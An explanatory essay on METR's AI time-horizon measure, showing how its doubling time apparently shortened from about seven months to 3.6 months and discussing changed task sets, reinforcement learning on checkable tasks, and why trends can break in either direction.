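METR's time horizon is one of the most widely quoted trends in AI. To measure it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has an AI model attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with David Rein of METR, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This doesn't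 mean the model works for that long, or that it can do half of what a person does in that time.

When METR first published the measure in March 2025, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon's annual growth had therefore risen from 3.3-fold to tenfold. The middle column of the table starts from the March 2025 figure and applies the original rate.

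| Date | Horizon at the first published rate | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | | About 1 hour |
| November 2025 | 2.2 hours | 4.8 hours |
| November 2026 | 7 hours | Up to 27 hours |

At the original rate, models would have reached 27 hours around the end of 2027. METR had already noted in its first paper that progress seemed faster in 2024 than before, but the evidence came from only a few models. A forecaster who switched to every new rate on so little evidence would often have mistaken noise for a change in the trend.

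The set of tasks changed as well. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR had to add longer ones to measure newer models. The last row of the table therefore isn't strictly comparable with the first. The different mix of tasks could explain some of the change in pace, though probably not a tripling.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three measures and points to a likely cause. All three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers, so developers can use reinforcement learning on a very large scale. A fourth measure showed no clear acceleration, but it included only about a year of data from before the first models trained this way. If Epoch AI is right about the cause, the faster pace may not extend to work that is hard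 to check.

### Why a break can go either way

A steady trend is often the net result of several forces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better tools raise the number of drugs per research dollar by 10% a year, while tougher competition and regulation cut it by 16%. Output per dollar then falls by about 7.6% a year and halves roughly every nine years, as it did under Eroom's law. If competition and regulation ease and cut output by only 5% a year, it grows by 4.5% a year, even though the tools are improving no faster than before. If the tools stop improving instead, the decline speeds up. The trend looks the same in both cases until it breaks, so nobody can tell from the trend alone which will happen.

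To foresee the end of a trend, a forecaster has to know which of its causes is about to run out and roughly how much of it is left. Chip designers could do this for voltage because they could measure the leakage and calculate how fast it would grow. They also had to know whether there was another way to get the same result. Nobody found one that kept clock speeds rising at the old pace, but designers did find another way to get more computation from a chip.

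With a fixed budget of training computation, a developer can raise reinforcement learning's share from 1% to 50%, a fiftyfold increase, but can then at most double it. If this shift was the main reason METR's time horizon began growing faster, growth should slow once the shift is complete. METR's November figures showed no slowdown. This may be partly because AI now speeds up the research itself, as METR concluded it does at Anthropic, and nobody has worked out how large that effect could become.
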